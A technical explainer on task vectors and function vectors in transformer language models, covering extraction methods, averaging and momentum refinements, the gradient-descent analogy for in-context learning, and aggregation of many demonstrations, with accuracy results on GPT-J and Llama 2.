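# Optimizing task vectors directly instead of extracting them from demonstrations

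## Task vectors and how they are extracted from demonstrations

A task vector is a list of a few thousand numbers that, when inserted into a language model's internal activations, makes the model perform a particular task even if the prompt contains no instructions or examples. Researchers first described such vectors in 2023. They extracted them by running a model on a prompt full of examples and saving part of its internal state. Later work has tried to get better vectors by averaging or correcting the extracted ones, or by training new ones from scratch.

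### Inside the model

The models here are transformers, the kind of neural network behind most large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector of *d* numbers, called its hidden state. A stack of *L* layers updates these states one after another. GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model common in this literature, has *d* = 4,096 and *L* = 28.

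A layer adds to the hidden state instead of overwriting it. For the last token of a prompt, the update at layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j} a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of a small network that works on each token separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head *j*. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, so 448 in all. Heads are the parts that move information between tokens. A head gives a weight to the current token and to each earlier one, multiplies their hidden states by two fixed matrices (its value and output matrices, together the OV circuit), and writes the weighted sum into the current token's state. Anything that the last token's state contains about the rest of the prompt got there through some head.

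After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by one more matrix, the unembedding, which gives a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The model's prediction of the next token is these scores converted to probabilities. Each layer adds its updates to the hidden state, so a vector that a researcher adds at layer 9 stays in the sum, and every later attention head and feedforward network at that position receives it as part of its input.

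Given the prompt "Italy → Rome, Japan → Tokyo, France →", a capable model continues with "Paris", although nobody has changed its weights or told it that the task is to name capitals. This is in-context learning. The two complete pairs are demonstrations, "France" is the query, and the arrow is the separator. Without the demonstrations, "France →" could be followed by a currency, a translation, or a continent, for example. So somewhere between the demonstrations and the output, the model has to represent which task it is doing.

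### Copying the state at the separator

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that this representation is a single hidden state. On their account in-context learning has two stages. The early layers compress the demonstrations *S* into a vector θ, and the later layers apply the rule that θ encodes to the query *x*, without going back to *S*. An ordinary run of the model cannot test this, since the arrow's hidden state draws on the query as well as the demonstrations, and the later layers still have access to both. Their procedure separates the two:

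1. Write a prompt with demonstrations and end it with a dummy query, an arbitrary input that nobody cares about: "Italy → Rome, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →".
2. Run the model and copy the hidden state of the last arrow after layer ℓ. This is θ, the extracted task vector.
3. Start a second run on "France →" alone.
4. At layer ℓ, overwrite the arrow's hidden state with θ, let the remaining layers finish, and read off the next token.

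If the model answers "Paris", it must have got the task from θ, because the second prompt has no demonstrations, and the country from the prompt, because θ came from a run about Peru. They also tried blocking the arrow's attention to the query instead of using a dummy query, but that worked poorly. To choose ℓ, they tried each layer on a development set, and accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in models of quite different sizes.

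Using a task vector in place of demonstrations kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of in-context learning across 18 simple tasks with one-token answers and seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, while the same prompts without a vector reached 10–20%. On country to capital, GPT-J scored 19% with neither, 72% with the vector and 80% with demonstrations. Results varied widely across tasks and models. GPT-J converted letters to lower case perfectly with demonstrations but scored 46% with the vector, and Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model, fell from 76% to 26% on English to Spanish.

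Hendel and colleagues also gave the model demonstrations of one task while injecting the vector of another. When the demonstrations showed the past tense and the vector was for gerunds, the model produced the gerund 95% of the time. This is good evidence that later layers rely mostly on the state at the separator, at least for tasks this simple.

### Summing the outputs of a few heads

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) extracted a similar vector by a different method. As a rough first test, they averaged the last token's hidden state over many prompts for one task, then added the average to a prompt with no demonstrations. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced correct antonyms 24.3% of the time. A whole hidden state contains much more than task information, so they looked for the attention heads that supply that information.

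The search has three parts. First they ran 100 prompts of ten demonstrations each and averaged every head's output at the last token, which gives a mean output $\bar a_{\ell j}^t$ for each head and task *t*. Next they spoiled some prompts by shuffling the answers ("Italy → Tokyo, Japan → Rome, France →"), so that the model is less likely to get the query right. Then, on a spoiled prompt $\tilde p$, they replaced the output of one head with its mean from the good prompts and measured how much probability returned to the correct answer *y*:

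$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j}^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

CIE stands for causal indirect effect. Averaging it over 25 spoiled prompts for each of 18 tasks gives every head one score, and the ten best heads in GPT-J form the set $\mathcal{A}$. (Ten is where accuracy levelled off for most tasks; they took 20 heads for Llama 2 7B and 100 for the 70B model.) The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' mean outputs on that task:

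$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_{\ell j}^t$$

The heads are the same for every task. What differs between the capital vector and the antonym vector is only what those heads write.

Todd and colleagues add $v_t$ to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way up the model, at layer 9 in GPT-J. Across six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5%, while adding the averaged hidden state instead gave only 9.5%. Llama 2 70B's accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8% with $v_t$. These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten demonstrations, but removing this filter changed the results little. The vectors also work outside the format they were extracted from. For example, GPT-J normally continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but it continues with Amsterdam when the capital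 vector is added.

### Replacing and adding

Hendel and colleagues replace the hidden state at layer $\ell$ with the task vector, setting $h_\ell := \theta$, while Todd and colleagues add their vector to the hidden state, setting $h_\ell := h_\ell + v_t$.

Replacing the hidden state at the arrow discards whatever it had gathered about France by layer ℓ, so the remaining layers have to retrieve the country again from its own token. That may be part of why the best layer is in the middle, where θ is complete but enough layers remain to retrieve the country. Adding the vector keeps the existing state, but the result then depends on the vector's size and on any unrelated information it carries, and an averaged hidden state carries a lot. GPT-J scored 68% on antonyms when Hendel and colleagues replaced the state and 24.3% when Todd and colleagues added an average one. The comparison is only suggestive,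 since the prompts and word lists differ (GPT-J got 43% of the antonyms in Hendel's set with no vector).

Replacing a hidden state can be written as adding a vector to it. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, define the extracted vector as $\theta = h_{\ell,\mathrm{ICL}} - h_\ell$, the state from the prompt with demonstrations minus the state from the bare query. Adding $\theta$ to $h_\ell$ gives $h_{\ell,\mathrm{ICL}}$, the same result as overwriting it. But this difference changes with every query, because $h_\ell$ does. A function vector uses the same *d* numbers for all queries, which is harder to make work.

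### Where the copies fall short

Extracting a task vector involves some fitting, because the layer is chosen through a small search. In a typical recipe in Hendel's style, *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) collects 100 prompts of 60 demonstrations each, injects the resulting vector at each candidate layer for 100 fresh queries, and uses the accuracies to select a layer for that task. The choice strongly affects how well the vector works. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose nearly all their effect in late layers, and Yang, Cho and colleagues describe Hendel's vector as highly sensitive to the injection layer too.

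The dummy query also affects the extracted vector. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, varying both the demonstrations and the dummy query, and the vectors clustered by task, so the query's effect is usually small compared with the task's. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic problems such as linear regression and found task vectors that were often weak and mixed with information about the query. On linear regression, injecting the extracted vector gave a squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random prediction, and in-context learning did somewhat better than the vector. Those models had only three layers, so the result applies only loosely to large ones. To reduce the query's influence, researchers usually average the separator's state over many prompts, which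 *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) treats as standard practice.

How well a task vector works also depends on which demonstrations it is extracted from. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, ran four extraction methods on each of 20 random draws of 30 demonstrations, and accuracy varied between draws even within a single method. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, found a stronger effect with in-context vectors, a related kind extracted from differences between activations and added at every layer. Two such vectors, made from the same number of demonstrations and applied at equal strength, could have vastly different effects. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025)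 conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations before it. If so, this variation is expected, because a poor demonstration would contribute directly to the vector.

Function vectors use heads chosen by a causal score that tests one head at a time, so two heads that help only in combination will both score low. Yang, Cho and colleagues object to one-at-a-time selection for this reason. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives some evidence that the selection method matters. It ranks heads by how far their outputs deviate from a predicted average. On one task, its top ten shared only two heads with the causal top ten, yet summing their mean outputs scored 0.40, against 0.27 for the causal set. One task is not enough to show that the new ranking is better in general, but it does show that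 the causal top ten is not the only set that works.

In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that a plain sum gives every chosen head a weight of one and every other head a weight of zero, and that there is no reason to think the model weights its heads this way. For some tasks, there may be no small set of heads to find. Brumley and colleagues found that function vectors in Llama 2-Chat 7B did well on tasks where the top 20 heads had large causal effects, such as mapping countries to capitals, and badly where the effects were small. When the task was to turn negative sentences into positive continuations, the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction.

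All of these are limited by how much the model works out from its demonstrations, because that is what a copied vector contains. GPT-J names the previous letter of the alphabet correctly 42% of the time from demonstrations and 36% of the time with the extracted vector. The limit is not strict, since on the *next* letter the vector scored 100% and the demonstrations 86%. But in most of Hendel and colleagues' results, the vector scored lower than the demonstrations.

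### What there is to optimize

One can sort the improved methods by how far they let the vector depart from what the model computed on demonstrations.

The most conservative ones keep the extracted vectors and do fixed arithmetic on them, such as averaging over several separators in one prompt. No training takes place. A step further, Saglam and colleagues keep the mean head outputs but learn their coefficients by gradient descent, with a separate weighted sum for each layer:

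$$v_\ell^t = \sum_j \omega_{\ell,j}\, \bar a_{\ell j}$$

In GPT-J, that limits the vector at any one layer to the span of 16 given directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. Kwon and colleagues drop the restriction to head outputs and instead aim for injection to reproduce the model's own in-context predictions. They use ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) to fit a linear map from the query's hidden state without demonstrations to the change that demonstrations would have made in it, so each query gets its own vector. Yang, Cho and colleagues use no demonstrations. They inject a vector of trainable parameters θ and optimize it to minimize $-\log p(y_q \mid x_q, \theta)$, the usual loss on the correct answer, with the model's weights frozen.

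| What the method optimizes | What the fit chooses | Queries it needs for the fit | Numbers fitted at GPT-J's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on extracted vectors | Nothing | None | 0 |
| Coefficients over activations | One weight per head | With labels | 448 |
| Match to in-context outputs | A linear map that produces the vector | Without labels | 16.8 million |
| Free vector | The vector itself | With labels | 4,096 |

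The last column does not rise steadily because freedom here depends on what the vector is trained to match, not on how many parameters are fitted. The regression fits a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, but its target is still in-context learning. The free vector has far fewer parameters and is trained only on the labels, so a weak in-context representation no longer limits it. However, it is also no longer guaranteed to resemble anything the model computes on its own.

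The abbreviation LTV refers to a different method in each of three of these papers. It stands for the Learnable Task Vector of Saglam and colleagues, which is the weighted sum of head outputs; the Linear Task Vector of Kwon and colleagues, which is the regression; and the Learned Task Vector of Yang, Cho and colleagues, which is the free vector. This report calls the last one a "trained task vector".

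Ilharco and colleagues originally coined "task vector" for the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task and its weights before. Hendel and colleagues deliberately reused the term for vectors in activation space, citing a shared motivation. A weight-space task vector for GPT-J has about 6 billion entries and permanently changes the model when added, while an activation-space one has 4,096 entries and affects only the run in which it is used.

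## Refining an extracted vector by averaging and momentum

One way to improve an extracted task vector is to extract several and combine them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) extract several from a single prompt in *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*. A prompt with ten demonstrations has an arrow after every input, and the model forms some representation of the task at each arrow. They average these representations, then push the average further in the direction the representations change from one demonstration to the next. They call the two steps inner optimization and momentum optimization, on the theory that a model processing demonstrations does something like gradient descent. The averaging works fairly well, although the theory is doubtful.

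### Saving attention outputs instead of a hidden state

Li and colleagues do not copy the hidden state at one layer. They save what the attention heads write into the last arrow at each of the first *L* layers, and join these outputs into one long vector:

$$V = a_1 \,\|\, a_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, a_L$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the combined output of the heads in layer ℓ, ‖ means concatenation, and the result is the state vector. In Llama 2 7B, where each layer's output has 4,096 numbers, a state vector covering 14 layers has 57,344. To inject it, the method runs the model on a new query and replaces the arrow's attention output with the saved one in each of the first *L* layers. No information from the rest of the prompt therefore reaches the arrow until layer *L* + 1.

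Inserting an unmodified state vector has exactly the same effect as overwriting the hidden state, as Hendel and colleagues did. The arrow token is the same in both runs, and the rest of its hidden state depends on the attention heads' outputs, so restoring those outputs also restores the hidden state.

Attention outputs and hidden states stop being equivalent forms of a task vector once they are modified, because the feedforward network in each layer is nonlinear. For example, averaging the attention outputs from two runs does not give the average of the two hidden states. This difference may matter in practice. Li and colleagues tried momentum directly on hidden-state task vectors in a preliminary experiment and found no improvement on average. They suspect that those vectors are too unstable for momentum to help.

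They choose *L* separately for each task, using accuracy on a development set. Averaged over six tasks, accuracy rises with *L* up to about layer 14 and then falls. Their explanation, which matches the two-stage account of Hendel and colleagues, is that a state vector extending too far into the second stage also contains part of the answer to the dummy query.

### How attention resembles a gradient step

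The names of the two methods come from a piece of algebra that Li and colleagues take from earlier work by Dai and others. Take one attention head at the last arrow. It computes a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$ from the hidden state $x_i$ of every token up to that point. It also computes a vector *q* from the arrow itself (confusingly, this is called the head's query, and it has nothing to do with the query in the prompt). Its output is

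$$a = \sum_i p_i v_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j \exp(k_j \cdot q/\sqrt d)}$$

The formula for $p_i$ is the softmax, which turns the scores $k_i \cdot q$ into positive weights that sum to one. Now drop the softmax and the factor $\sqrt d$, and use the raw scores as weights:

$$a \approx \sum_i v_i (k_i \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big) q$$

Each $v_i k_i^\top$ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row *r* and column *c* is the *r*-th number of $v_i$ times the *c*-th number of $k_i$. Some of the tokens belong to the demonstrations and the others to the final query and its arrow. Writing $W_0$ for the part of the sum that comes from the final query and its arrow gives

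$$a \approx \Big(W_0 + \sum_{i \in \text{demos}} v_i k_i^\top\Big) q$$

Compare this with training a linear layer $y = Wx$ on some examples. The gradient of the loss with respect to *W* on one example is $(\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial y_i)\, x_i^\top$, which is also an outer product. After one gradient step on all the examples, with learning rate η, the layer computes

$$\Big(W + \sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Big) x, \qquad e_i = -\eta\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}$$

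The two expressions have the same form. The keys correspond to the training inputs, the values to the error signals $e_i$, and $W_0$ to the layer before training. So one can describe the head as a linear layer that starts from its behaviour without demonstrations and takes a gradient step on them. (Strictly, each demonstration contributes one outer product per token.)

The approximation loses a good deal by dropping the softmax. With the softmax, the attention weights must sum to one, so each extra demonstration takes weight away from the tokens already there, including those of the final query, and $W_0$ is no longer a fixed starting point. Without it, the contributions add up, so twenty demonstrations change the output about twice as much as ten. Raw scores can also be negative, unlike softmax weights.

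A deeper problem is that nothing in the head corresponds to an error. In training, $e_i$ depends on how wrong the layer's current output is, and it shrinks as the layer improves. The value $v_i$ is just a token's hidden state multiplied by a fixed matrix, without comparison to any target. The loss $\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i v_i \cdot (W k_i)$ with a learning rate of one does produce the right update, but one can construct such a loss for any sum of outer products, including one that merely stores a list of pairs for later lookup. So the algebra alone does not show that the head is learning from its examples.

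Li and colleagues also treat the activation *a* as a set of trained parameters, which the algebra does not justify. In the formula, the parameters are the matrix in brackets, and *a* is that matrix's output for one particular *q*. They offer the simplification only for "qualitative analysis" and list the lack of a rigorous theoretical foundation among their limitations.

### Whether pretrained models do gradient descent

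Whether a language model's in-context learning behaves like gradient descent would be an empirical question even if the algebra were exact. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that most of the evidence for this comes from the wrong kind of model. According to *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), experiments suggest that transformers trained on random linear regression problems learn to implement gradient descent. Language models, however, train on ordinary text, which does not consist of lists of inputs and outputs for a single family of tasks.

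Other evidence comes from hand-constructed weights meant to show that a transformer can perform a gradient step. Shen and colleagues point out that one such construction, by von Oswald and colleagues, needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero. The matrices in LLaMA 7B are far less sparse. The construction also has the number of demonstrations built into one of its matrices, and it is unclear how a model could learn this in training.

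Shen and colleagues mainly argue that in-context learning is sensitive to the order of its demonstrations, whereas gradient descent on a batch of examples is not, because it adds up the gradients. When they put eight AG News demonstrations (news items labelled by topic) in ten different orders, LLaMA 7B's output probabilities varied significantly more under in-context learning than under fine-tuning, even when fine-tuning used stochastic gradient descent or Adam instead of plain gradient descent.

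This rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent. It is weaker evidence against the looser claim that each attention head does something similar. In a deep model, the hidden states of later demonstrations already depend on the earlier ones, so order could affect the output even if every head only summed outer products.

Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the same one, two, four or eight demonstrations that they gave it in context, and compared the ten most likely next tokens. Fine-tuning and in-context learning shared fewer of these tokens than two in-context runs with the demonstrations in different orders. Fine-tuning also used examples much less efficiently, reaching 42% accuracy on AG News from 8 examples and 69% from 512. Updating only the value matrix of a single middle or late layer, which is closer to what the theory proposes, did not close the gap with in-context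 learning. They could not test every subset of the weights, so updating some other subset might still match in-context learning, and they conclude that the equivalence is an open hypothesis.

Li and colleagues cite this work but describe it as a modification of the theory concerning batch size, and do not answer the objections. They say they are interested in applying the analogy, and an average can be useful whether or not the analogy holds. Others have continued to build on the analogy. In *Iterative Vectors*, Liu and Deng extract what they call meta-gradients from a model's activations, refine them over several rounds, and apply them while the model runs, also without backpropagation.

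### Computing the refined vector

Suppose the prompt has *N* = 10 demonstrations followed by a dummy query. Let $V_i$ be the state vector at the arrow that comes after *i* complete demonstrations. At that arrow, the model has seen *i* answered examples and one input whose answer is still to come, so each demonstration's input serves as a dummy query for the ones before it. One run of the model therefore gives ten usable vectors. Inner optimization is their plain average. In practice Li and colleagues use only the last seven, because the early arrows have too few examples before them:

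$$\bar V = \frac{1}{7} \sum_{i=4}^{10} V_i$$

They borrow this idea from model soups, which average the weights of several fine-tuned models. The averaged model often performs better than the individual models.

Momentum optimization starts from the change between neighbouring arrows, which Li and colleagues interpret as the influence of one demonstration and treat like a gradient:

$$E_i = V_i - V_{i-1}, \qquad \hat V = \bar V + \mathrm{opt}(E_1, \dots, E_N)$$

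In ordinary training, momentum keeps a running total of past steps and lets old ones fade, so that steps which agree build up and steps which alternate cancel out. Li and colleagues use a retention rate of 0.5, which they chose from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but they do not write out the rule behind "opt". The textbook version is

$$m_i = 0.5\, m_{i-1} + E_i$$

starting from zero, and the example below assumes that opt returns the last $m_i$.

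Take three state vectors with two numbers each: $V_1 = (2, 0)$, $V_2 = (4, 2)$ and $V_3 = (6, 1)$.

1. The average is $\bar V = (4, 1)$.
2. The differences are $E_2 = (2, 2)$ and $E_3 = (2, -1)$.
3. The running total is $m_2 = (2, 2)$, and then $m_3 = 0.5 \times (2, 2) + (2, -1) = (3, 0)$.
4. The refined vector is $\hat V = (4, 1) + (3, 0) = (7, 1)$.

The first number rose steadily from 2 to 4 to 6, and momentum carries it past the last value to 7. The second went up and then partly back down. Its changes cancel, and it stays at the average. (If opt added up all the running totals instead of returning the last, the result would be (9, 3), so the missing detail is not trivial.)

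Substituting the definitions gives the same result in one line:

$$\hat V = -\tfrac{1}{6} V_1 - \tfrac{1}{6} V_2 + \tfrac{4}{3} V_3$$

These coefficients depend only on the number of vectors and the retention rate, so they would be the same for any task and model. Neither method computes a loss or runs a backward pass, and the vector does not change in response to how well it performs. Li and colleagues tune only *L* and the retention rate. Inner and momentum optimization are both fixed linear combinations of activations, so the term "optimization" is an analogy.

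The analogy for $E_i$ has a further weakness. Neighbouring arrows follow different inputs, so each has its own *q*. If $W_i$ is the matrix in brackets at arrow *i*, then

$$a_i - a_{i-1} = (W_i - W_{i-1})\, q_i + W_{i-1}(q_i - q_{i-1})$$

The first term could be read as a gradient step, at least in part. The second comes from changing the input, say from Japan to Peru, and has nothing to do with learning the task. Averaging many vectors tends to cancel terms like the second, while taking differences introduces them.

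Li and colleagues support the momentum step by projecting the state vectors for several tasks onto two dimensions. Vectors from the same position in the prompt cluster together, the first position stands apart, and the clusters drift as the position increases. They interpret the drift as a gradual build-up of task information, which momentum could extrapolate. The plots fit that interpretation, but the vectors might also drift because the prompt gets longer. Repeating the plots with shuffled answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

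### Accuracy with and without demonstrations

Li and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets. Most map a word or name to a single token, such as an antonym, a French translation, or the instrument a musician plays. They used ten demonstrations and one dummy query for each task, counted an answer as correct if its first token was right, and repeated everything with five random seeds. Their main models were Llama 2 7B, from 2023, and GPT-J, from 2021.

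They report two settings. In one, the test prompt contains only the query. In the other it also contains the demonstrations, and they inject the vector anyway. The accuracies in percent, averaged over the six tasks they present as their main results, are:

| Injected vector | Llama 2 7B, query only | Llama 2 7B, with demonstrations | GPT-J, query only | GPT-J, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
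| None | 0.3 | 72.5 | 3.0 | 55.8 |
| Function vector | 22.8 | 65.8 | 24.4 | 54.9 |
| Extracted task vector | 53.7 | 71.8 | 35.6 | 54.7 |
| Averaged state vector | 63.9 | 73.0 | 41.5 | 56.4 |
| Averaged, plus momentum | 65.2 | 73.8 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

Averaging accounts for most of the gain. On the query alone, the averaged vector beat the extracted one on all 12 tasks in Llama 2 7B and on 10 of 12 in GPT-J. The evidence for momentum is much weaker. In Llama 2 7B, it beat the plain average on five tasks, lost on six and tied on one, and across all 12 it raised the mean only from 76.0% to 76.3%. The headline gain of 1.3 points comes largely from one task, matching products to companies, where accuracy rose from 64.5% to 71.3%. Momentum did better in GPT-J, improving accuracy on eight tasks and raising the mean from 47.8% to 49.7%.

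Even with both averaging and momentum, the refined vector is less accurate than ordinary in-context learning. Llama 2 7B keeps 90% of its in-context accuracy on the six tasks, and GPT-J keeps 78%. The gap remains in larger models. On the three tasks that Li and colleagues also ran with larger versions of Llama 2, the refined vector scored 65.5% at 7B, 57.4% at 13B and 65.5% at 70B, while in-context learning rose from 70.3% to 72.2% to 76.9%.

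When the demonstrations are still in the prompt, adding the refined vector does slightly better than demonstrations alone, by 1.3 points in Llama 2 7B and 1.6 in GPT-J. In GPT-J, about three quarters of that gain comes from the task about musicians' instruments, where accuracy varies by several points between seeds. These gains are weak evidence that the vector adds information the demonstrations lack.

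The baselines may also be weaker than in the original papers. On country to capital in GPT-J, Li and colleagues' extracted vector scored 31.6%, while Hendel and colleagues got 72% from the same kind of vector. Averaging raises the score to 45.5% and momentum to 52.9%, so both refinements together recover only about half of the difference. The prompts and country lists differ between the two papers, but a baseline this low leaves averaging a lot of room to help. Li and colleagues describe function vectors as an average over ten heads, whereas Todd and colleagues summed the heads and used 20 of them in Llama 2 7B. If Li and colleagues' experiments followed their description, their function vectors were much smaller than the originals and probably weaker. Even so, these function vectors beat the refined state vector in GPT-J on several simple tasks, such as forming plurals (69.3% against 62.5%).

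### Stability, AG News and speed

Averaging more clearly improves stability. When Li and colleagues extracted a single vector from Llama 2 7B for naming a landmark's country, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 26.3 points across the five seeds, compared with 1.7 for the averaged vector. Over the six main tasks, averaging reduced the mean standard deviation from 12.7 points to 3.7, and adding momentum reduced it further to 2.6.

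In another test on three tasks, Li and colleagues varied the demonstrations and the dummy query separately, with 100 versions of each, and found that the dummy query mattered more. Vectors for the same task can evidently differ a lot in accuracy even if they cluster together. An average over seven arrows includes seven different dummy queries, which dilutes the effect of any one of them.

The low spread with momentum is surprising if Li and colleagues used the textbook rule above. For seven vectors, that rule multiplies the last vector by 8/7, subtracts 5/14 of the one before it, and gives the rest small weights. If the vectors had independent errors of equal size, the result would have about ten times the error variance of the plain average, and more than that of the last vector alone. Either the errors at neighbouring arrows are strongly correlated, or their implementation takes smaller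 steps.

The refined vectors do poorly on AG News, where the model reads a headline and the first few sentences of an article and has to label it Business, Science, Sports or World. Llama 2 7B scored 76.0% with demonstrations, 47.8% with the extracted vector, 52.0% with the averaged one and 50.0% with momentum. The function vector did better than all three, at 57.7%. In GPT-J, the refined vector reached 61.3%, still 15 points below in-context learning. One possible reason is that AG News has much longer inputs than the other tasks. The early layers normally collect information about the article at the arrow, and the state vector overwrites it with information about other articles. The later layers can easily look up the input again when it is a single word, but this may be harder when it is an article.

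The refined vector works outside the arrow format. When asked "What instrument did X play?", with a musician's name in place of X, Llama 2 7B gave the exact answer 8.7% of the time without the vector and 67.3% of the time with it. The vector can also override the user's request. When the English-to-French vector was applied, the model answered "What is the meaning of biography?" with "It is biographie."

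Leaving out the demonstrations made the models 2.6 to 3.0 times as fast on one A100 GPU. The speedup comes entirely from the shorter prompt, so an unrefined vector would give the same speedup. When the demonstrations were kept and a vector was injected, the models ran at 92% to 99% of normal speed.

Li and colleagues also used state vectors to compress up to 100 demonstrations. They split the demonstrations into small groups, extracted a vector from each group, and then combined the vectors.

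### Replacing momentum with Adam

If the differences $E_i$ behaved like gradients, other standard optimizers should work on them too. Li and colleagues tried Adagrad, RMSprop and Adam. On the six main tasks in Llama 2 7B, with only the query in the prompt, momentum scored 65.2%, Adagrad 11.7%, Adam 6.7% and RMSprop 0.8%. With no vector, the model scored 0.2%. Putting the demonstrations back in the prompt hardly helped. With the RMSprop vector, the model then scored 1.5%, compared with 71.0% without it, so injecting that vector almost completely disables in-context learning.

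In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues took this result as a sign that state vectors differ from parameters trained by gradient descent. In the published version, they instead attribute it to the small number of steps, which gives these optimizers too little history, and to settings carried over from ordinary training without retuning.

The settings probably explain the size of the collapse. All of these methods start from the averaged vector, which scores 63.9% alone, so an optimizer taking very small steps would have stayed near that score. Scores near zero mean the steps were large enough to outweigh the average. But the way these optimizers scale their steps suggests a more basic problem. They divide each coordinate's step by a measure of how large that coordinate's recent steps have been. If one number in the state vector changes by 2 between arrows and another by 0.01,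 Adam moves both by about the same amount. This is often useful in training, because the sizes of gradients are a poor guide to how far each weight should move, and the next gradient can correct a bad step. In a state vector, however, the sizes are part of the attention heads' output, and the differences are all fixed before the first step, so later ones can't correct a bad step.

Momentum avoids this because it only adds and subtracts whole vectors, which preserves the relative sizes of their entries. It is also the only one of the four optimizers that reduces to a weighted average with some negative weights, so we can explain its success without gradients.

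## Combining many demonstrations into one vector

Averaging over the arrows of one prompt uses only the demonstrations in that prompt. Someone with a hundred labelled examples could put them all in one prompt, but long prompts are slow to process and may exceed the model's context window, the number of tokens it can process at once (4,096 for Llama 2). A vector extracted from ten of the examples is noisy and doesn't use the other ninety. Several methods therefore run the model on many short prompts and merge the results into one vector.

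### Average and divide-and-conquer aggregation

Li and colleagues compare two ways of merging state vectors. Both start by splitting the examples into random groups, for example 100 English words with their French translations into ten groups of ten. Average aggregation extracts a state vector from each group and takes the mean. Divide-and-conquer aggregation adds a second prompt:

1. In each group, pick one example at random, such as "circle → cercle", to serve as the dummy query. Hide its answer and use the other nine examples as demonstrations.
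2. Run the model on each group's prompt and save the state vector at the last arrow.
3. Write a second prompt from the ten dummy queries, this time with their answers, and end it with a new dummy query.
4. Run the model on the second prompt. At the arrow after "circle", inject the state vector from that word's group, and do the same for the other nine.
5. Save the state vector at the final arrow. This is the aggregated vector.

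In the second prompt, the arrow after "circle" holds what the model computed from the nine other examples in its group. The model's attention then combines information from all ten arrows at the final arrow, so some groups can have more influence than others, whereas a plain average gives each group a weight of one tenth.

Li and colleagues tested both methods with 10 to 100 examples on four tasks, in Llama 2 7B and GPT-J. With 10 examples, both methods did worse than ordinary in-context learning, but they improved with more. Divide-and-conquer started behind the average but improved faster and finished ahead. Two further datasets showed similar trends. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results with 10 examples to having few group vectors. Having few probably hurts divide-and-conquer more, because its second prompt then contains very few demonstrations and its final vector depends on a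 single dummy query.

These tasks are a poor test of whether aggregation gets around the context limit. Apart from AG News, the inputs are just words or names, so a hundred demonstrations would probably take fewer than 1,000 tokens and fit easily in Llama 2's window. For such tasks, the relevant baseline is one prompt with all hundred examples.

### What splitting the prompt saves

Attention compares each token with every token before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length. If each example has *t* tokens, one prompt with 100 examples needs about $(100t)^2 = 10{,}000t^2$ comparisons. Ten prompts with ten examples each need $10 \times (10t)^2 = 1{,}000t^2$, and the second prompt of divide-and-conquer adds $(10t)^2 = 100t^2$. The total is $1{,}100t^2$, about a ninth of the cost of the long prompt. (A token attends only to earlier tokens, which halves all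 these figures and leaves the ratio unchanged.)

The saving in total computation is much smaller. Most of the arithmetic in a transformer is multiplication by weight matrices, which takes the same amount of computation for every token however long the prompt is. In Llama 2 7B, comparing tokens accounts for only about 8% of the arithmetic even when the prompt fills the context window, and it would equal the rest of the arithmetic only at around 50,000 tokens. Divide-and-conquer also processes 110 examples instead of 100, which could cancel the saving.

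The larger saving comes after extraction, when the model can answer each new query without any demonstrations in the prompt.

### Why an average of short prompts differs from a long one

*From Compression to Expression*, a 2025 paper, gives a way to compare an average with a long prompt. <br>

The paper splits the task vector from prompt *i*, which has *K* demonstrations, into three parts:

$$h_i(K) = \mu(\infty) + \big[\mu(K) - \mu(\infty)\big] + \big[h_i(K) - \mu(K)\big]$$

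Here $\mu(K)$ is the mean vector over many prompts with *K* demonstrations, and $\mu(\infty)$ is the value this mean would approach with unlimited demonstrations. The first bracket is the bias, which is how far $\mu(K)$ is from that limit. The second is the noise in a single prompt. On simple letter and list tasks, the length of the bias and the squared length of the noise both shrank roughly as 1/*K*. Injecting the mean vector worked consistently better than injecting vectors from individual prompts.

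Now suppose that one averages *G* such vectors and that their noise is independent. With constants *b* and *s* for the sizes of the bias and the noise, the expected squared distance from the ideal vector is about

$$\frac{b^2}{K^2} + \frac{s^2}{GK}$$

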